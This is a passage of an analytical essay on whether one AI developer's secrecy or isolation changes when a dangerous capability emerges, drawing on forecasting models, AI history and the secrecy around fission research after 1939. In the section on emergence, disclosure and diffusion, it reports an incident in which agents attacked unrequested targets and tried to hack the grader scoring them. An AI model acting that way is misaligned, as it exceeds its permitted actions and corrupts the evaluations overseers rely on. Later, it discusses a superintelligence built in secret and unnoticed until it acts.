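# Whether One Developer's Secrecy or Isolation Changes When a Dangerous AI Capability Appears

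## What it means for one developer to change the date

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when a system will first be able to do a given thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network unaided or guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A lone researcher, a company, a military team or an international laboratory might build the first such system, and the builders might work in secret or cut off from the rest of the field. Forecasters disagree about whether any of this changes when the capability arrives, and about whether it makes the arrival safer.

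Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, come close to saying that the developer makes no difference. Writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, they argue that a technology appears soon after its prerequisites do, whoever is working on it. They cite inventors who independently created the same device, and GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in 2023. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough processing power to train such a model existed only from about 2020.

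Two years is a short wait for most inventions but a long one in AI. The three also write that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", which would still change the date. Their thesis is mainly about which technologies humanity ends up with, so someone could accept all of it and still think that one developer brought a capability forward by several years. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published soon afterwards, rejects "total technological determinism" and holds that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. That claim concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it doesn't settle the question of dates either.

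Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described a tension in his own strategy: a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Both remarks can be true, but if a leader speeds up the companies behind it, its absence would delay the field by more than its lead over the next company suggests. Amodei does not estimate the size of either effect.

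People often confuse whether a developer can change the date with whether it can afford to try. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a petition whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledged that no single lab can afford to slow down alone. They may well be right about what slowing would do to the lab, but that tells us little about when the capability would appear. A company could ruin itself by stopping, whether that delayed the capability by a year or not at all.

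### Three dates

Defining "the date" resolves part of the disagreement. The emergence date is the day some system anywhere first has the capability, whether or not outsiders know. The disclosure date is the day outsiders learn that the capability exists. The diffusion date is the first day that people other than the first developer and those it selects can use the capability.

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. In March 2030, Alder builds a system that can find and exploit software flaws without help. Birch, which learns nothing from Alder, builds one in January 2031 and announces it at once. Either company would need three months to bring its system to market if it chose to sell it.

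| | Alder announces and sells | Alder keeps it secret | Alder never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | March 2030 | March 2030 | January 2031 |
| Disclosure | March 2030 | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| Diffusion | June 2030 | April 2031 | April 2031 |

Alder's secrecy delays disclosure and diffusion by ten months but does not change the date of emergence. Someone who follows only announcements and product launches cannot tell the last two columns apart, even though a dangerous system existed during those ten months in the world with a secret Alder and not in the world with no Alder.

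Which date matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that strangers will misuse the system, the date of diffusion matters, and secrecy helps as long as nobody steals the system. If the worry is that the system itself will do damage, the date of emergence matters. The date of disclosure matters to people who have to prepare, such as those who patch software. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competing AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities produce profit and risk only after a lag, when the firm deploys them. The assumption about risk looks too optimistic, because a system can evidently do harm while its developer is still testing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the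 grader evaluating their performance.

### Secrecy and isolation

A secret project keeps its results, methods and working systems from others, while an isolated one gets few ideas, people, money or computing resources from outside. A military laboratory that reads every public paper and publishes none is secret but not isolated, whereas a hobbyist who posts everything online can still be isolated if he has one graphics card and no colleagues. The distinction matters for dates because isolation slows the project itself, while secrecy mostly slows other developers by cutting off spillovers (the progress that one developer makes because of what another published, leaked or showed to be possible).

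Decent historical evidence supports both effects. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, roughly one in 25. It lifted nearly all of the orders together on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same class and year, then tested whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy shortened. It did among inventors and firms without wartime research contracts, whose secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. Contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, showed no detectable effect.

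The damage was temporary. The difference appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which Gross reads as a missing generation of follow-on work. The orders did keep the inventions secret, since new technical terms from the secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. The study cannot show how many years any particular device was delayed, because citation counts measure how much people built on an invention, not when they would have built a later device without the order. Secrecy also disrupted the owners' own work, as firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields.

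The best evidence on isolation comes from the First World War, which split the scientific world into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the other side's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, so scientists more likely had not seen the new papers than refused to cite them. After 1914, the output of papers by American biochemists, who had depended on frontier research from abroad, fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists, who had depended on research from home. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign work by citations as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

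A 30% loss is large for the isolated scientist, but its effect on the date when anyone first succeeds depends on who else is trying.

### Two models of the delay

One developer changes the date by the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the capability would have emerged if that developer had not existed or had not acted. Two very simple models give quite different estimates of this delay.

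The first model treats discovery as random. It assumes that N teams work independently, each with the same constant chance of success per unit of time, λ. The probability that one team has not succeeded by time t is e^(−λt), and the probability that none of the N teams has is that figure raised to the power N, or e^(−Nλt). The group therefore behaves like a single team with rate Nλ, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(Nλ). Removing one team increases the expected wait to 1/((N−1)λ), an average delay of 1/(N(N−1)λ).

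Economists have used this set-up for decades to study patent races, a line of work that *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces to Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In these models, each firm's time to success has the same exponential form and shortens as the firm invests more. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses a version for automated research, in which parallel branches each have a chance of success every round. When the chances are small and similar, K branches cut the expected wait roughly by a factor of K.

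With λ at 0.1 a year, so that a team working alone would expect to need ten years, the figures are as follows.

| Teams | Expected wait (years) | Wait with one team fewer (years) | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With five teams, there is a four in five chance that the missing team would not have come first, in which case its absence changes nothing. Otherwise, the capability arrives when one of the other four teams reaches it, which takes another two and a half years on average. One fifth of 2.5 years is the average delay of half a year in the table. So we can correctly predict that one team in five will hardly matter and still find afterward that the team that got there first saved us years.

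Teams are rarely equal. If one team has a rate of 0.3 per year and four others have 0.05 each, the expected wait is still two years. Removing a weak team adds less than three months to the wait, while removing the strong one adds three years. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing one when a single developer has most of the talent or money.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that isolation cuts a team's rate by 30%, as it cut the wartime biochemists' output of papers. By the same arithmetic, a team with no rivals would expect to take over four years longer. With five equal teams, the first success would come about a month and a half later if one team were isolated, and about ten months later if all five were isolated from one another.

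The other model leaves out chance. All teams follow a shared trend, set by the growth of computing and common knowledge, and each trails the leader by a fixed lag, say 0, 2, 4 and 7 months for four companies. Removing the leader delays the capability by two months, and removing any one of the others doesn't delay it at all. Even removing the first three delays it by only seven months. This is roughly the view behind Amodei's "nearly as fast", and it explains why people who hold it put their hopes in coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With these lags, no company could gain that much time by stopping alone.

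A short lead can still be worth a great deal to the company that has it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs whose chances of winning the commercial prize depend only on the differences between their arrival dates. If every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's chances would change. Fierce competition over a two-month lead is therefore not evidence that the winner moved the emergence date by more than two months.

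### What the models leave out

In the lottery model, past work doesn't improve a team's chances, so a team nine years into its work is as likely to succeed next month as one that started yesterday. With five teams, the expected gap between the first success and the second is two and a half years, which is longer than the expected wait for the first. Real gaps should be much shorter where progress accumulates and rivals pass the same milestones in turn. The shared trend model allows for accumulation, but it takes the trend as given, as though no company had helped produce it.

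Both models also assume that a missing team's resources disappear with it. In practice, its engineers would find other jobs and its chips would go to other buyers, so the remaining teams would speed up and the delay would shrink. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets this aside by holding the compute (processing power) behind each frontier fixed when the number of labs changes, to isolate the strategic effect of having more or fewer rivals. That effect also matters, because a firm that loses its closest competitor may spend less.

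The gap between the leader and the next developer can understate how much the leader brings the date forward, because the leader's work also helps its rivals. Suppose a company is two months behind the leader, but the leader's papers and products saved it five months of work. Without the leader, the capability would have come seven months later. Just knowing that something can be done, without any hint of how, might save a rival some of those five months by helping it choose which line of work to fund.

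Both models assume that the other teams would eventually develop the capability. They fail if it depends on a rare insight that only one team has and nobody else is close to having. In that case the lottery has only one ticket, so the formula for the delay divides by zero, and the shared trend has no second team to measure from. Such a case is hard to recognise at the time, and even afterwards if the idea became public and everyone else stopped looking.

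To estimate the counterfactual delay from a real episode, an analyst needs to know who else was working on the problem and with what resources, since a lone team and a front-runner among five call for quite different estimates. The analyst also needs to know what leaked, whether through publications, departing staff, theft or news of the success, and how much later the others developed the capability. This gap should be measured between the dates the capability emerged, not the dates it was announced, because the runner-up may have kept its success quiet too. The gap equals the delay only if the others carried on as they would have without the leader. It understates the delay if they learned from the leader and overstates it if they gave up after losing the race.

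## The lone researcher

Around 2010, many people working on human-level AI expected the decisive ideas to come from a handful of individuals and thought that large sums of money would hardly help. On that view, one person working alone could affect when a capability emerges, despite being the smallest possible developer and usually the most isolated.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 participants in AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Participants estimated when AI would pass four milestones, and how the dates would change if the field received $100 billion a year. Most didn't expect the money to help much. Many thought that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and several thought that so much funding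 would slow the field down by shifting scholars' attention to money and administration. Participants also estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI able to pass as human in conversation came from an open source project, the US military or a private company. Most thought the risk depended on the developer, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

The survey's sample was tiny, at 21 people, and not neutral. AI Impacts (2014), in *AGI-09 Survey*, pointed out that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive, and that a typo led some of them to consider $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Goertzel and colleagues took the participants' doubts about funding as sincere because the participants stood to gain most from the money. That reasoning would be more convincing if the money were sure to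 reach them. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, the journal article on the same survey, reported that participants were particularly sceptical of funding concentrated on only a few approaches, and such a crash programme could easily have excluded most of them.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a second poll, taken at the Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom asked which type of organisation would first develop a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, and 35 people responded, a response rate of about 41%. Participants gave the highest probabilities to industry, academia and the military or government, with no significant difference between the three. They generally gave lower probabilities to small independent groups, individuals and open source projects. Sandberg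 and Bostrom warned that the sample was small and self-selected, and that some participants had come in groups that presumably shared the same views.

The two results can be reconciled, because a small number of people may find the decisive idea while a large organisation, possibly their own employer, builds the system that uses it. A lone researcher could therefore change the emergence date either by building the dangerous system or by finding something that lets somebody else build it sooner.

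### Yudkowsky and Hanson on small projects

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about the first of these possibilities in blog posts from late 2008 and in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself from modest ability to far beyond anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. "A brain in a box in a basement" became shorthand for this idea, and his institute hoped at the time to build such a system. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to bring very fast growth, but he thought the whole economy would grow together and no single project would leave the rest behind.

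Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s, Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have changed the outcome, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that come from a large community of builders and users.

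Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most important factor, how directly each improvement feeds into the next. A better word processor makes its programmers a little more productive, while an AI that improves its own thinking can use all of the improvement to look for the next one. He believed this kind of feedback explained why human brains, but not Engelbart, had taken over the world.

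Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning one round brings more resources for the next. It narrows when competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, so their remaining dispute was over which factors would prevail in AI. The same factors determine how long the world would have to wait for a second developer if the first had never existed.

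In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, a reviewer checked each prediction and thought Hanson had done slightly better overall. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts that Hanson considered a promising route to AI. Most of the predictions that bear on small projects favored Hanson.

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them big, separated the AI of the day from superhuman AI. Hanson thought that powerful insights were rare and that progress came mostly from small refinements. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson's view, partly because Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on the previous model. But one fairly simple design now handles many tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Yudkowsky has since claimed this as a successful prediction,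 but the reviewer searched the book and couldn't find it in any clear form.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether progress would spread from one project to the next. Yudkowsky thought an improvement to one AI project would be of little use to the others, because the projects of 2008 each had their own design. Hanson replied that new technologies always start out with many different designs and settle on a standard once people learn what works. He was right about this. Nearly all leading systems now use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text.

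Some readers of the review objected that little of what one AI system learns is passed on to others, because developers mostly retrain each new model instead of building on an old one. That may be true, but the spread of methods matters more to when a capability appears, and methods clearly did spread. It is harder to say how well they spread now. In a 2025 online discussion, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what had made language models more efficient since 2019, and another participant answered that the information was "substantially proprietary".

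The debaters disagreed most about computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's if somebody knew how to write the program. Hanson thought that AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. From 2012 to 2020, the compute behind the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and the extra compute nearly always mattered to the results. The reviewer remarked that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found those years very surprising.

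Yudkowsky answers that researchers needed so much compute because they weren't clever enough to do without it. His old estimate was about what a desktop could run in principle, and the record of large training runs can't disprove that. But nobody has come close to writing such a program, even though desktops have been cheap for decades and many people have had time to try.

The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is more mixed. Yudkowsky expected an AI with the right design to rediscover most of that knowledge quickly, whereas Hanson thought AI would need civilisation's accumulated content. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level in 2017 without seeing a single human game. Language models, by contrast, learned from a large share of everything people have written. The need for this text is less of an obstacle to a lone researcher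 than the need for compute, since much of it is free to download.

### AlexNet and Muon

The reviewer's main evidence on compute was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that is often cited as an example of what a few people can do with cheap equipment. Alex Krizhevsky built it with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto. He trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. The training set was about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories from ImageNet, a public collection. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as wrong if the right label was not among the program's first five guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%.

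AlexNet's lead was large, but other researchers were already using its main ingredients. Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, were training the same general type of network on graphics cards by 2011. That year they won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with about half the error rate of the people who took the same test. Krizhevsky's team cited their work. AlexNet was still a big step, because the Swiss group's pictures were small and the signs came in only 43 types. But several groups could have taken that step with hardware from any computer shop and photographs anyone could download. If the Toronto group hadn't existed, a similar network would probably have won the ImageNet contest within a year or two.

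Krizhevsky was hardly isolated, even in 2012. He relied on a university department, on CUDA (Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards) and on the many people who had labelled the training photographs. He and his two collaborators published their method and sold their small company to Google in 2013, so they affected when later systems appeared mainly by persuading others to follow their approach.

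A more recent case shows that an individual can still contribute. In October 2024, Keller Jordan, working outside the large AI companies, introduced Muon, an optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters as it learns from examples. With standard optimisers, a few strong directions tend to dominate each adjustment to a layer. Muon rescales the adjustment so that all directions count about equally, which lets the network learn more from the weak ones. Jordan tried it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and it improved the record by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the training time of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 13.3 hours to 10 on the same eight chips. But Jordan drew on earlier work at Google and MIT, and other people in the contest tested and refined the method.

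Large developers adopted Muon within months. In February 2025, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported that with two modifications for larger models, Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard optimiser, AdamW. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, which it had trained with a further modified version of Muon because the original became unstable at that size. Jordan went to work for OpenAI.

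The true saving is in doubt. In 2025, Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the best optimisers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

A rough calculation converts these figures into time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, a developer who needs half as much compute reaches a given level about six months sooner. Reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.35 saves about two and a half months, and a factor of 1.1 saves less than four weeks. These are upper limits on how much Jordan's discovery changed the date, because they assume that nobody else would have found anything similar in the meantime and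 that only compute was holding developers back.

If Jordan had kept Muon secret, he would have had a slightly faster way to train small models but no means of training a large one. The large developers would have gone without it until someone else had the idea. An individual with a discovery like this can make a capability appear sooner by sharing it, but can't reach the capability first by working alone.

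### Why scale favours large developers

In 2012, Krizhevsky, then a student, trained the world's best image-recognition network on two graphics cards in his computer. Over six days, the cards could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4, over ten million times as many. A good gaming card running at a steady 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to perform them.

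Renting data-centre chips is quicker but expensive. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, a training run of GPT-4's size would cost around $13 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The commenter expected the price to fall about sevenfold in five years. If the compute used in leading training runs kept growing 4.1 times a year, it would increase more than a thousandfold over the same period. An individual with a fixed budget would therefore fall further behind each year, even though the budget would buy more compute.

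An individual can use better algorithms too, but they may not make up for a small budget. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that new algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That would have helped small developers a great deal if they could have had the whole gain, but results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of it went to developers with a lot of compute.

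Researchers took a small transformer and removed the previous decade's innovations one at a time, measuring how much more compute the network then needed to predict text as accurately. Most innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions suggested a total factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured only 7.9 when they tested all the changes together against the older design. With generous allowances from other studies for better data and untested methods, the total for small models stayed below 100.

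They then compared how different designs improve as compute grows. Before transformers, the usual design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and the gap grew to 29 times at a harder level. They extended the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

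A new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed another factor of 3.7. The old and new rules give almost the same results in small models, so the gain there is very small. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two gains that depend on size make up 88% of the total.

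For a developer limited to about 10^16 operations, algorithms improved by an estimated factor of only 20 over the decade. Hardware improved more over the same period.

Much of this rests on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had about 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large error when they extend the curve to compute budgets thousands of times bigger. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than LSTMs, so LSTMs may do better than they did in these tests. The study leaves out the methods that turned language models into step-by-step reasoners after 2023. Even so, the gap between the two designs widened within the measured range, so the basic pattern doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

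These results also complicate the verdict on Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single design change accounts for 72% of the gains on the logarithmic scale, and most other innovations made little difference. That looks a lot like Yudkowsky's idea of progress through a few deep insights. But the change helped developers with large computers far more, so it did not let a small project overtake a big one.

Gundlach and colleagues add that some important ideas may look unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments, which would keep people without much compute from discovering them. That was true of the rule for dividing compute, but the transformer beat the LSTM severalfold even in their smallest comparison. Optimisers may be an especially good area for individuals to work on. When Gundlach and colleagues compared two older optimisers, the better one's advantage stayed about the same as models grew,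 so a person with a few chips could have measured it correctly.

An individual can also avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A large developer has already paid to train the model, so someone who removes its safeguards or adapts it to a harmful purpose mostly changes the date of diffusion. The date of emergence would change only if the modification produced a capability that the large developers didn't yet have.

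### A cheaper kind of AI

All of this evidence comes from neural networks of roughly the current type, whose data and compute requirements keep individuals out. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the first superintelligence, an AI that works things out far better and faster than people in practically every field, will come from a different type of AI. He expects a small group to build it, with little money and almost no warning.

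Byrnes starts with the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, is a fairly uniform sheet that repeats the same kind of circuit about a hundred million times. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. From this, Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning method that nobody understands yet and that language models lack. The brain shows that this kind of intelligence is possible, but reveals very little about how to achieve it.

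He guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch will take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card supplies, although he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips to save time. He thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further work, and at most two calendar years. He contrasts this with the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

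He thinks the gap will be short because the new AI won't begin by imitating people. A language model becomes useful quickly by learning from what people have written, but is then hard to improve beyond human ability. A system that must work everything out for itself will look useless for a long time, but whatever finally gets it to a human level of understanding should soon take it further. He compares this to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which needed a lot of training to play like a skilled person but little more to play far better.

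One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom stay undiscovered for long. He offers some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and points out that mathematicians have failed for generations to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might still turn out to be short. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden, which is all his argument requires, but they don't show how likely that is in this case.

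The most detailed reply came from a commenter called Ryan, who did not dispute that a new type of AI might appear. He expects the first version to be inefficient and useful only on an enormous computer. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a far larger cluster would have used the same approach to automate much of AI research. Developers could also get useful results earlier, from weaker versions, by combining the new method with language models or having it imitate people at the start. Ryan added that Go programs took years to go from skilled amateur to champion, and estimated that getting from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

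Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps and keeps only what helps, the brain's method should consist of many parts, perhaps twenty, each useful without the later ones. Researchers would then find the parts one at a time, and machines would improve gradually. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version might work a little but do nothing that language models don't already do better, so nobody would notice it. Someone else pointed out that the steam engine also developed in small steps, but a modern one copied piece by piece may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

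The answer depends mainly on how long the inefficient stage lasts. If it lasts for years, large developers will dominate it, because they can buy enough compute to make up for a poor algorithm. If it lasts for weeks, a small group could pass through it before anyone else noticed. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Ryan's view, though only by analogy. They confirm that one new design can be worth more than a decade of refinements, as Byrnes's argument requires. But the transformer was most useful to developers with the largest budgets, while Byrnes needs a design that makes large budgets pointless, which no major advance in language models has done so far.

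Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new approach could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. Developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. A leading laboratory willing to bet on a new approach could give it enough compute for a brain-sized model almost at once. He also expects the laboratories to have proposals for new approaches ready to try when the current one stops improving. A small group would then have to keep its discovery secret from the start, because it would lose its lead soon after a large company understood the discovery.

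Byrnes still holds his view but has changed how he puts it. In early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he said he should not have predicted that language models would "plateau", since they keep improving in many ways. He admitted that, if pressed, he would have to say their abilities had surprised him. He maintained that they struggle with problems their training data doesn't cover, and that a different type of AI will eventually surpass them. In the 2025 essay he had guessed that this would take 5 to 25 years. If language models keep getting stronger in the meantime, the new type of AI will have to do more to impress anyone, and a language model in a large company's data centre will be more likely to find the new method first. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever be independent enough to do such research.

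Even if Byrnes is right about the cost, it doesn't follow that any particular small group makes much difference to the date. He believes the new approach will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train a superintelligence. If one group dropped out at that stage, another would need at most 30 person-years to take its place, which is less than two years for a team of twenty, and other groups would probably have started already. The delay could be much longer if only one group had the central idea and kept it secret, since everyone else would have to discover it from scratch.

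Secrecy would therefore matter more in this future than it did for AlexNet or Muon. Byrnes thinks the only way to slow down on purpose is for a single group far in the lead to keep its algorithms secret and use its lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months, not years. He also doubts that the builders would release anything, or even use it much themselves, before they had a superintelligence. It could emerge on rented chips in an office no regulator had a reason to visit, and outsiders might not learn of it until it acted.

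## The atomic bomb and the secrecy of 1939 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best documented case of a secret military team, and several people have proposed a national or international AI project modeled on it. The United States ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 in as much secrecy as it could. Physicists had tried to keep the underlying results quiet before the project began, and Soviet spies copied its documents while it ran. Historians can therefore compare the secrets that were kept with those that leaked.

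Atomic bombs and nuclear reactors both depend on a chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it, a process called fission. The split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei.

### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did about it. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935, he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

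News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it safer to assume it would happen. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy.

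No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, but Szilard and his friends then talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay publication. On 31 March they proposed that everyone do the same. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. British colleagues promised support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

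Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were visibly promoting. He thought the proposal came too late, because an American news agency had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington already had his result. On 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

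That paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and perhaps had the same effect in the Soviet Union. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes and that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". This seems to overstate what the pact could have achieved. Paris and Columbia were the only groups doing this kind of experiment, and they had got the same answer within weeks of each other. Newspapers were already writing about uranium explosions. If Joliot had agreed to the pact, it might have delayed the official programmes by some months.

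After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in America and the Soviet Union carried on. Szilard held back his own paper arguing that a reactor would probably work. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that reactors would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that this element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him not to publish. But in June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published their observation of the first step in the same process, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission.

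The protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined a committee on scientific publications, and he used the position to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission before they printed it. His group let harmless papers through and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising the authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within weeks, American fission research had disappeared from the journals without any government involvement.

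The Berkeley article gives a rough check on how much Turner's secrecy mattered. Weart thought that Turner's paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. But Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that the Germans read McMillan and Abelson's article that summer and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Werner Heisenberg, used it to correct his own ideas about a bomb. A year and a half later, the Germans had still developed nothing from the clue. A long German army review from February 1942 praised the new element in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters described no work on it.

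### Graphite

Of the withheld results, historians argue most about the one on graphite. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so the first reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen, works very well, but only one plant, in Norway, produced it on a large scale. Factories already made graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton.

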